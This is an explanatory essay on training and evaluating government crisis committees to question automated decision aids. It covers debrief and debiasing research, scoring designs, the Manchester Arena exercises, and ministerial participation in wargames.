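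There is good evidence that people are more likely to carry out an intended action if they tie it to a particular occasion. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), pooled 94 tests of such "if–then" plans and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. None of the tests involved a cabinet committee, and many concerned private goals such as exercise.

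The rule also has to be easy to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The committee could therefore have the source log on the table from the start, instead of having to request it.

The controller reveals the cause only at this point. The committee rereads its rule and asks whether it would want the same rule if the aid had been right. It would, because a three-minute check would have done very little harm in that case too.

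### How much debriefs help

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. Three samples had extremely large effects, and without them the average falls to 0.54.

The paper translates an effect of 0.67 into a 25% improvement, and later work, including Muñoz and colleagues (2022), repeats the figure. All the percentages in the paper match a calculation of rank on a bell curve, in which an effect of 0.67 puts the average debriefed team ahead of 75% of the teams that had no debrief, instead of 50%. That is a substantial gain, but it is easy to misread as 25% fewer mistakes.

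A larger review, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), covers 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and finds an average effect of 0.79. This differs from the earlier review's result, perhaps partly because Keiser and Arthur included several kinds of training outcome, such as participants' satisfaction and confidence, while the earlier review counted only performance.

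The reviews differ more on which features matter.

| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the debrief to the team or the individual | Helps: 1.20 when a team reviews itself and researchers score the team, 0.41 when they score individuals | Helps consistently |
| Facilitator | 0.75 with one and 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Teams do best when they lead their own review |
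| Objective records, such as video | Little difference: 0.66 with, 0.62 without | Help consistently |
| Structure | Unclear: 0.69 for high and 0.54 for moderate, with one sample for none | Helps in the military, makes little difference in health care |

The figure of 1.20 for teams depends heavily on two of its ten samples, which are among the three extreme results. The other eight average 0.55. It still makes sense for the grid committee to review its conduct as a committee, since seven people made the error at 19:09 together.

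The later review has the better evidence on facilitators, because two samples are too few to support the earlier review's comparison. One experiment also suggests that teams can debrief without an instructor. In *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education*, Boet, Bould and colleagues (2013) put 40 operating-room teams through a simulated crisis, a debrief and a second crisis. Teams improved about equally whether they debriefed themselves or an instructor led the discussion. But a surgeon and a nurse may be able to correct each other more easily than a liaison official can correct a minister, and nobody seems to have tested self-led debriefs chaired by a minister. A reasonable compromise is for the facilitator to supply the timeline and the cards, keep the steps in order and leave the analysis to the committee.

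Debriefs in the earlier review averaged 18 minutes, and longer ones did not produce larger effects. This is some reassurance for organisers whose game overruns into the 45 minutes.

These averages probably overstate what one debrief would do for a committee. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared people with their own earlier performance, so ordinary practice could explain part of the gain, although studies with separate control groups found a similar effect. Effects were also much larger for subjective ratings of performance (1.07) than for objective measures (0.58). Participants went through three debriefs on average. *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a student thesis, followed undergraduate discussion groups over a semester and found no overall improvement in their performance.

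More importantly, neither review isolates the effect of debriefs on bias. Most of the samples in the earlier review were medical, and a resuscitation team can get faster and better coordinated without learning to doubt a confidently worded summary. The case for using debriefs against automation bias rests on good evidence that they improve performance in general and a plausible argument that players can correct an error once they have seen how they made it.

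### Questioning a judgment before acting on it

A debrief comes too late to change the decision it examines. The committee can use several techniques to raise the same doubts before an order goes out, and it can practise them in the debrief on a decision it has already made.

The simplest method is to consider the opposite, which means asking why one's judgment might be wrong. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students with strong views on the death penalty evaluate research on whether it deters murder. The students were less biased when told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. In a review, the chair could therefore ask, "If this summary had said 'probably an accident', would we have accepted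 it without seeing the log?" instead of saying "let's keep an open mind".

Considering the opposite doesn't always work. A systematic review, *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019), includes one study of the technique, which found no effect on people's decisions. Asking for too many alternatives can even backfire. *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) reports that people who had to list ten ways a past event might have turned out differently found this difficult and went on to see the actual outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. The chair should therefore ask for only two reasons why the attribution might be wrong.

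Another technique is the premortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed. In the grid exercise, the controller might say at 22:05, "It is tomorrow morning. The accusation was a disaster. Take two minutes to write down why." Each member then reads out one reason, starting with the most junior. Someone who would hesitate to criticise the plan can do so without seeming disloyal, because everyone has been asked to.

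Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), cites a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington describe that experiment in *Back to the Future*. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated the outcome as certain, but the researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct.

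*Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, reports a more direct test. Students read a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than other ways of criticising it did. Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on the plan. A committee could also use a premortem to talk itself out of sending the fuel, so the technique is best kept for orders that are hard to reverse.

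Scenario work takes longer. Before choosing a response, the committee writes short accounts of how the blackout might have come about (an attack, a faulty update, or an update that somebody tampered with) and asks what each would lead it to expect by 22:00. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker tested how working with scenarios affects confidence. Students who had worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges when they estimated uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. But scenarios too extreme to be believable could leave people surer of their original view. An organiser who wants the committee to take the update seriously should therefore not present it alongside far-fetched scenarios such as a solar storm or a secret coup.

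*Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment in which scenario planning reduced the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. Ministers may show this effect if they react differently to "the aid is right nine times in ten" and "the aid is wrong one time in ten". Being less sensitive to wording makes a person's decisions more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

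Experienced people may respond differently from students. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and colleagues report field experiments with professionals judging long-term investments. Using several scenarios did not consistently raise or lower the professionals' confidence, but it shifted their judgments, often towards more flexible investments. For a crisis committee, that shift may matter more than a change in confidence, because a flexible order can be adjusted once the engineers' results arrive.

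Imagining a single scenario in detail can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and people then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. A committee that spends twenty minutes planning its response to an attack, and none on an accident, may become more certain, even without new evidence, that it has been attacked.

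The choice between these techniques depends largely on how long they take. Considering the opposite takes about a minute and fits into any move. A premortem takes about five minutes, so the committee has time for only one, before its final decision. Full scenario work would take up most of a move and is better done in advance or in the debrief.

### Games and videos that teach about bias

Officials can also train against bias individually, outside exercises. In the computer game *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player is an amateur detective looking for a neighbour who has become involved in her employer's fraud. The player's choices tend to reveal three biases, including confirmation bias, which is looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. After each episode, the game explains the biases, shows how they have misled professionals, gives the player personal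 feedback and sets practice problems.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested this game, a second game about other biases, and instructional videos on the same biases. A single session with a game reduced scores on tests of bias by about 32% or more immediately, and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced scores by at least 19% at both times. The effects were large and surprisingly durable, but participants knew their judgment was being tested, and officials in a real crisis get no such notice.

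In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested students at a French business school without their knowledge. The students signed up to play *Missing* on various dates. During those weeks, a different teacher gave them a business case in an ordinary class, without mentioning the game. Each student had to decide whether a racing team should start a race on a cold day, when its engine might fail. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. A graph of past engine failures looks inconclusive by itself. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of the races without failures, could see that the cold made failure almost certain.

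In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, and most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. The abstract first gave the reduction as 29% but now gives 19%, which fits the raw figures (13.4 is 19% of 72.2).

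The students chose their own dates, so who had training before the case was not random. More organised students might have signed up earlier, and the trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for that score and for grades. It was larger among the 94 students who played within three days of the case on either side (48.0% against 72.7%). Students who played just before and just after the case are probably more alike, which makes selection a less likely explanation, but those who played before it had also just finished their training.

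It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the reduction was equally strong whether students had trained up to 11 days or at least 43 days before the case. But 56.8% of the first group chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the second. That difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the 9-point gap between the second group, which had only 57 students, and the untrained students. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the training still worked after six weeks.

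Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for every adequate study of whether training to reduce cognitive bias lasts or carries over to other tasks, and found only twelve. All twelve retested people after at least two weeks, most with encouraging results, and eleven used games. Only one tested whether the benefit carried over to a different kind of task. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that this training substantially improves real-life decisions.

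That seems right, especially for a crisis committee, because the people in these studies were mostly students deciding alone. A student who has learned to look for the second graph can simply look for it, but an official may have to interrupt a defence minister to ask for it. No study seems to have compared 90 minutes of a game with 90 minutes of a short exercise and its debrief. If ministers have time for only one, the exercise is the better choice, because they can practise a rule with the colleagues who will have to follow it. The game suits staff who can play it alone beforehand, since that takes no time from the rest of the committee.

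## Measuring whether the training worked

After the debrief, the ministers may tell the organisers that the grid exercise was the most useful afternoon of their year. They may return for another session because they liked this one, but they might have been just as pleased with an exercise that taught them to distrust every warning.

### Four questions

Evaluators of training often use Donald Kirkpatrick's model, which separates participants' reactions, their learning, changes in their behaviour and the results for the organisation. A crisis committee may go years without a crisis in which to apply its training, so evaluators also need to assess its decisions in a new exercise separately.

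| Question | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did participants like it? | A short survey at the end | People can enjoy an exercise that teaches them nothing |
| Did they learn? | A test before and after, such as judging what two copied reports are worth | People can know what to ask and still not ask it |
| Do they decide better in a new exercise? | Scored decisions in an unfamiliar scenario, and a comparison group | The new scenario may be easier, or too much like the old one |
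| Do they decide better at work? | Records of real decisions by trained and untrained officials | Crises are rare, and the officials who got the training may differ from the rest |

A survey that asks participants about preparedness can still measure only their reactions to the training. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed they were better prepared after a pandemic tabletop exercise. They may have been right, but they had not yet faced another emergency and could not know how they would have handled one without the exercise. Questions about confidence have the same weakness, and a committee that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will probably check less.

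Surveys are better at collecting complaints. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps, a complaint that organisers can act on.

### A design that a ministry could use

Suppose twelve regional crisis committees are willing to take part. The organisers draw lots, and six committees do the training now while the other six wait. All twelve play a test exercise before the training and another after it. Six months later they play a third, and then the waiting committees get their training.

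The test scenarios need different stories with the same structure. If the grid exercise comes first, the next might involve contaminated drinking water, again with twenty statements from a decision aid, three of them false. A second blackout with a second faulty update would only test whether players remember the answer. The water scenario may be easier, so half the committees in each group should play it first.

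Without the waiting committees as a comparison, the organisers couldn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having played before, or of a real cyberattack in the news that month. The waiting committees should spend the same number of hours on ordinary preparation, such as talking through the national emergency plan. Otherwise the study may show only that some preparation is better than none.

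Trainers shouldn't score their own trainees, because a trainer who hopes the course worked may hear a long silence as careful thought. Two outsiders can score the transcripts instead, after a clerk removes dates, names and any mention of the training. They need a written list of behaviors to look for, such as whether anyone asked about the source of an attribution before the committee approved an order naming a culprit. If the two scorers often disagree, the list is too vague.

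Researchers can recruit officials for controlled studies. *How Can We Make Disaster Management Evaluations More Useful?*, by Beerens, Tehler and Pelzer, reports an experiment with 84 Dutch mayors and crisis managers. The experiment was about how to write evaluation reports, and reading a report takes a mayor much less time than three exercises, but the participants were the kind of people most studies of automated advice leave out.

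### Scoring forty decisions

Counting how often people reject wrong advice isn't enough to show whether the training worked. In a hypothetical test, two committees, Group A and Group B, each make 40 decisions between two options, with a recommendation from a decision aid each time. The aid is right 30 times and wrong 10 times. With only two options, a committee that rejects wrong advice picks the right answer. Both committees have the same score before training.

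| | Before training | Group A afterwards | Group B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 30 | 27 | 26 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, out of 40 | 27 + 3 = 30 (75%) | 26 + 7 = 33 (82.5%) | 18 + 7 = 25 (62.5%) |

Both groups now follow 3 wrong recommendations instead of 7, but Group B has learned to distrust good advice too. It has stopped following a third of the good advice it used to follow, and it makes more mistakes than before. A trainer who reported only the drop in wrong recommendations followed would call both courses a success.

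The measure d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, shows this more exactly. It converts the rates of following right and wrong advice into positions on a bell curve and takes the distance between them, which is zero when the rates are equal. Before training, the rates of 90% and 70% give a d′ of 0.76. After training, Group A's rates give 1.64 and Group B's give 0.78. Group B therefore rejects advice more often than before but is hardly better at telling good advice from bad.

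The percentage of correct decisions depends on how often the aid is wrong. If the committee's real aid were right 95% of the time, Group A's rates would produce about 86 correct decisions in 100, and the rates from before the training would produce 87. With so few errors to catch, even a slight reluctance to follow good advice causes more mistakes than it prevents. Group A could still be the safer committee if the errors it catches are the ones that start wars. Organisers should therefore report the two rates separately and say which mistakes matter most.

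### What ten wrong recommendations can show

Group A followed 7 of 10 wrong recommendations before training and 3 of 10 after. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals for the true rates are wide and overlap a good deal, running from about 35% to 93% before training and from about 7% to 65% after. If training had changed nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

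The evidence that Group B learned distrust is stronger, because it comes from 30 recommendations. Luck would produce a change as large as that from 27 to 18 only about 1.5% of the time. (Both calculations treat the 40 decisions as independent, which is generous, since a committee that misses one copied source will probably miss the next.)

Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 80 wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in four is wrong, that means 320 decisions, which is too many for a minister to sit through. Making the aid wrong more often would shorten the test, but players would soon notice and become suspicious. It is better to pool results from several committees, or from short cases spread over a year, and to write "3 out of 10" rather than "30%".

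### Seven ministers in one room

Twelve committees of seven provide much less information than 84 people tested separately, because members of a committee hear the same arguments and defer to the same chair. If 30% of the variation in individual scores lies between committees, the usual correction divides the number of people by 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.8. The 84 members then provide about as much information as 30 people tested separately. If the scorers count only each committee's joint decision, there are twelve results.

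Even a very small study can reveal a large effect. If three of six committees are chosen at random for training, there are 20 ways to choose them. If the training did nothing, the three trained committees would all outscore the three untrained ones by chance one time in 20. With four trained and four untrained committees, the chance would be one in 70. An average improvement that depends on one exceptional committee is much less convincing, however many people took part.

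When there is no similar committee to compare with, as with a national cabinet, the organisers can train one habit at a time. They might score the committee on ten short cases, teach it to ask for sources, score ten more cases, and only then teach it to ask what the automated aid doesn't monitor. If each habit improves only after its own lesson, general practice is an unlikely explanation. This would be decent evidence that the training worked for that committee, but not that it would work for others.

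### What reviews of exercises have found

Few published evaluations come close to this design. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies, 65 of them from the United States. Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. Organisations often found gaps in their plans. It was "not clear" whether the improvements lasted or led to a better response in a real emergency, because only a few studies had examined this.

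Beerens and Tehler (2016) found in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* that researchers often use disaster exercises in their studies but seldom examine how organisers evaluate them. They urged anyone who recommends an evaluation method to present evidence that it is useful. *Improving disaster response evaluations*, a later Lund University study of Dutch practice, found that people rarely make full use of evaluations and that it is unclear whether evaluations achieve their purpose.

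The evidence had not improved much by 2025. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies with lessons on running exercises for public health agencies. Ten described a single exercise. Only six reported enough to meet more than half the items on a standard quality checklist, and many of the lessons were reflections by the people who had built the exercise. One study surveyed its participants again after one month and after six months. The review excluded studies that reported only outcomes, so it isn't a count of successes and failures, but Chambers and colleagues also describe research on real emergencies as underdeveloped.

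*A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014) points out that large emergencies are too rare for most statistical tests. By then, the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but it had little systematic data to support the many anecdotes about better responses. Exercises may still work, but without better evidence, an organiser who promises a better response to the next crisis is guessing.

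### Two lessons from Manchester

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health services had rehearsed their response to very similar attacks in two exercises. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. Exercise Socrates ran in real time with 187 simulated casualties.

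*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own training higher than the other 50 did (3.61 against 3.06 on average). The two groups did not clearly differ on the survey's 17 other main measures. They rated their own performance similarly (4.06 and 3.94), and about nine in ten in each group said that their role had been clear.

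Skryabina and colleagues call their results "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. That is too strong for a survey in which people judged themselves and were not randomly assigned to exercises. But comparing staff who attended exercises with staff who did not could also hide a real benefit, because those who had missed them worked beside colleagues who knew what to do, and everyone used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. One interviewee said commanders would not have adopted the plan that night without the confidence they had gained from the Socrates exercise.

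The interviews are more persuasive than the ratings because some describe a particular decision. One responder had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to theatre after the bombing. An evaluator can check a claim like that against hospital records, unlike a general statement such as "I felt prepared".

In May 2016, the police also took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, which simulated a terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre. The force duty officer, the inspector in charge of the early response, was overwhelmed. Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that the chairman of the public inquiry into the bombing called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a better response. Police Professional's *Chief constable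 apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* reports the inquiry's finding that by 2017 the force knew about the problem and had failed to take adequate steps. Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had not acted on the lessons of earlier exercises.

Winchester Accord exposed the critical weakness a year in advance, but it was still there on the night. A ministry should therefore measure what it fixes as well as what its people learn. Each problem from the grid exercise needs an owner and a deadline, and the next exercise can begin by checking the list. For example, if the committee asked to have the source log on the table from the start, someone can check that it is there.

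Another approach is to compare the written evaluations of successive exercises. *Disaster exercises to prepare hospitals for Mass Casualty Incidents* (Verheul, Dückers and colleagues, 2018) used reports from two different times to investigate whether the strategic crisis teams of Dutch hospitals learn from taking part. This approach takes no extra time from senior staff, but it works only if the observers record the same things on both occasions.

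### Do wargames prepare governments?

In *Can wargaming help governments prepare?*, Zwarts and Palicka, who both work on wargames at RAND Europe, argue that wargaming helps decision-makers "plan smarter and respond faster" in a real crisis. Their article describes a game about regulating AI in health care, in which players usually agreed within minutes. It doesn't compare governments that played with governments that didn't, or players' decisions before and after a game. Quick agreement could mean that the players understood the problem well, or that nobody raised an objection.

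The Manchester evidence gives some support to the first half of the claim, because health services tested a plan in an exercise and then used it. The second half is harder to support. An interviewee thought the plan saved time because ambulance controllers didn't have to telephone each hospital, but the survey didn't measure response times. An exercise had also given the police the same kind of warning, but they didn't plan any better.

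Defence ministries run more wargames than anyone else, but GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, shows how hard it is to trace what a game achieves. The report examined the Pentagon's analytic wargames and excluded those for education, so it can't show whether games train people well. Officials told GAO that they could seldom link one wargame directly to a policy outcome, because games work best in a series and alongside other kinds of analysis. They also said that games don't predict what will happen and that no single game should justify a major decision.

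Some organisations never recorded or shared their results. Several officials didn't know the Pentagon's central collection of wargame records existed, and others thought nobody maintained it any more. Commercial interests can also influence a game. Officials at one military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a wargame to suggest buying systems it sold. This is another reason to have someone other than the training supplier do the scoring.

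GAO found that the Pentagon's wargaming guides shared 13 principles of quality, but that none of the armed services had standard qualifications for the people who run games. The Navy has since set requirements for game directors, developers and analysts, and the Air Force and Space Force have set educational standards. Those changes addressed three of GAO's ten recommendations, and the other seven were still open in its latest update. Better-qualified staff should produce better games, but the players may not make better decisions as a result. The Pentagon began pushing for more wargaming in 2015, and about five years later a practitioner wrote in War on the Rocks that "we still don't know" if its games are working.

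Exercises can familiarise people with a plan and expose gaps in it. It is plausible that wargames also improve the judgement of top officials, but these reviews and reports don't establish that. They deal mostly with plans, roles and coordination, and a committee could improve at all three while still accepting a false attribution.

### How often to repeat the training

Skills fade when people don't use them. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then perform worse than about 92% of people who have just finished training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than physical ones, and more on tasks that depend on accuracy than on those that depend on speed. Officials'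 ability to judge the sources behind an attribution is therefore probably among the skills that fade more.

Skills may also fade faster than knowledge. A 2012 review by Chih-Wei Yang and colleagues found this pattern among health workers trained in advanced resuscitation, whose skills and knowledge both declined within six months to a year. A minister may therefore stop asking the five questions for a decision aid months before forgetting them, so the follow-up test should have officials make decisions rather than answer a quiz.

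Most organisations run exercises at fixed intervals. NHS England requires hospitals to test their communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year, and run a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years, according to Skryabina and colleagues. They also note that there is little evidence on how long health workers retain what they practise. One of their interviewees panicked for a couple of minutes on the night of the bombing, then found their action card and "fell into training mode". The exercise had taken place two months earlier, and when asked, the interviewee didn't know whether the same thing would have happened after six.

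A better method is to choose the lowest acceptable score and repeat the training before people reach it. Suppose committees ask for the source in 9 out of 10 short cases just after training, 8 after three months and 5 after six, and the ministry wants at least 7. If the score falls steadily between three and six months, it reaches 7 after about four months, so a refresher is due by then. These figures should come from several committees, because one committee's ten cases are too few. Each test also gives people a little practice, so testing the same committees both times would make the skill look more durable than it is. The organisers should therefore test some committees only at three months and others only at six.

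A refresher can be as short as one fifteen-minute case on paper. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that simple simulations can give hospital staff many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. Exercise Socrates used ETS.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly ministers or their advisers lose the habit of checking automated advice. Their daily work might preserve it, because they regularly read briefings and can ask where they came from, but a long run of good advice might weaken it. Until there is data, one short case every three months and a full exercise every year is a reasonable starting point, with a scored test at each full exercise to show whether the gap between sessions is too long. A new chair should train on appointment, without waiting for the next scheduled session, because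 they won't have the previous chair's habits.

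## Involving senior officials and keeping exercises apart from real operations

Even if a ministry schedules regular refreshers, the minister may miss all of them, and the staff would then practise for crises in which somebody else decides. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, a policy piece from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a Pentagon wargame in which substitutes fill the room because the invited four-star generals and undersecretaries are in other meetings. The scene is an illustration with no attendance figures behind it, but the reasons for sending a deputy are easy to understand.

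### Why deputies come instead

Lack of time is the most ordinary reason, because officials have to fit preparation for a crisis that may never happen around immediate work such as that day's votes. The Scottish Government planned for a group of ministers to meet every six months to oversee pandemic preparedness. In early 2026 the group received a written update instead of meeting, and the Scottish Government's July progress report, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), gives no date for the next meeting.

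Secrecy also limits who can attend. If a game uses real war plans or intelligence, everyone in the room needs clearance, including the umpire and the person answering the telephone.

Some officials are afraid of looking unprepared in front of their own staff, while a few are relaxed about it. In Reuters' *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario*, the minister overseeing a drill for more than 370 officials admits to a reporter that there were still many shortcomings. But he was running the drill, so admitting this was easier for him than it would be for a participant who had forgotten who can order an evacuation.

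Senior people may also reveal what they would do in a real crisis. *Un exercițiu militar din SUA simulează o dronă care ucide civili*, in the newspaper Libertatea, gave Romanian readers David Ignatius's account of a game that included members of Congress. In the scenario, Russia attacks Moldova and one of its drones kills civilians in Romania. The members agreed that the American public would not support a firm response. Ignatius, who could watch only if he kept the players' names secret, wrote that such hesitation amounted to a signal that NATO's promise of collective defence had almost no force.

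Organisers can make it easier for ministers to attend. In the grid exercise, a deputy could play the first two moves and brief the minister at minute 50, so that she gives up 70 minutes instead of two hours. She would miss the chance to ask for evidence early, but she would practise taking over a crisis after a short briefing, which ministers often have to do. Using invented war plans reduces the need for clearances, and holding the first session without observers reduces embarrassment. Leaving the hostile state unnamed makes the players' choices less interesting to foreign governments. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this gets more ministers to attend.

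### Presidents, representatives and ministers who took part

Some very senior officials have taken part in exercises, including Weinberger in Proud Prophet. People who worked for President Jimmy Carter later said that he personally practised the procedure for ordering a nuclear strike.

In March 1982, Ronald Reagan sat in on part of a nuclear exercise called Ivy League. Thomas Reed, who worked on his National Security Council staff, describes it in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004). A former secretary of state, William Rogers, played the president while Reagan watched red dots, each marking a Soviet nuclear explosion, spread across a map of the United States. Using a stand-in kept Reagan's own choices secret but gave him no practice in making them. Reed thought the experience affected Reagan deeply. Its effect, if any, on his later decisions is hard to judge because he already disliked nuclear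 weapons.

In July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives took part in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. CSIS hosted the game, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. The scenario opened in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan, and American officials could not tell whether it was a threat, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Suspected Chinese hackers then attacked the ports, freight railways and airports that American forces would need. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while others seemed designed to preserve access for later. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the attacks were simulated by an AI agent trained on public documents about American and Chinese cyber strategy.

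The players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving forces would deter China or make things worse. The AI-related attacks used stolen credentials, interfered with logistics systems and spread misinformation. The last of these attacks was a prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions.

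DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, also calls the event a tabletop exercise. One member's remarks suggest that the agent reacted to what the players did, which would make the event a wargame in the sense used here.

Reporters had to leave before play began so that members could speak candidly. This probably improved the discussion, but it makes the game hard to evaluate. The committee's statement doesn't give the number of players or their decisions. Michael McCaul, who led the members, came away believing that Taiwan was ill-prepared. He was also unsure whether the Pentagon was making full use of AI agents like this one. These are one participant's impressions. Members of Congress don't command forces in a crisis, so playing officials and advisers may have prepared them better for overseeing crisis decisions than for making them.

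British ministers took part in Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest ever pandemic simulation. It was a Tier 1 exercise, which NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* defines as one that involves ministers and activates COBR, the government's crisis meetings. The government scheduled the main days for 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, according to the parliamentary record in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025). The three days covered the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it, and mitigation after containment failed.

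Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate on the exercise. Baroness Anderson, speaking for the government, said that "ministerial leads" had taken part and that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals. She did not say which ministers took part or for how long. Baroness Finn objected that the exercise was held on separate days with breaks between them, while a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting. Anderson replied that much of the purpose was to make sure the right people and processes were in place and that people knew each other. That purpose is sensible, but Finn was right that ministers don't practise deciding while exhausted if they rest for three weeks between phases.

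Pegasus followed a recommendation by the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering the first outbreak through to several waves over a number of years. The inquiry also recommends that, unless national security prevents it, the government publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan that says which body will take each step. The government has promised one Tier 1 exercise a year, with published findings.

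Live play in the first three phases ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025). The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) gives winter 2026 as the date for the full report, so the public will wait about a year for the full findings from the outbreak phases. The government can argue that the exercise doesn't end until the recovery phase, which it planned for summer 2026. Some early findings went into the strategy, which the government published in March 2026.

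### A right to object

The Inquiry also found that ministers did not sufficiently challenge the advice they received, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. That advice came from scientists, but ministers could easily fail to challenge a decision aid too, and a course on AI might not be enough to prevent this.

A course can teach officials that an automated aid may miss cases that were rare in its training data, or that an impressive analysis may lack the one clue to what an enemy intends. But a junior official who has learned this still has to interrupt a minister to act on it. She needs a formal right to object and senior people who will protect her when she uses it. Otherwise the first minister in a hurry will ignore that right, and everyone else will see that it can be ignored.

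British defence has guidance, training and an office for challenging plans, though these were developed mainly with human mistakes in mind. The Chilcot inquiry criticised the flawed intelligence and groupthink behind Britain's decision to invade Iraq. In response, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook that says anyone may challenge a plan and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". In 2022 the ministry set up the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which tests assumptions through wargames, outside research and red teams (groups assigned to find fault with a plan). With the Foreign Office, it has also developed a training pack on how to challenge.

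In a 2024 report for two British intelligence bodies, the Alan Turing Institute recommended short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings that rely on AI-enriched intelligence. The Covid-19 Inquiry wants red teams to come from outside government and the civil service. How closely these teams work with ministers also matters, because ministers may never hear from a distant team, while a team that is too close may come to share their assumptions.

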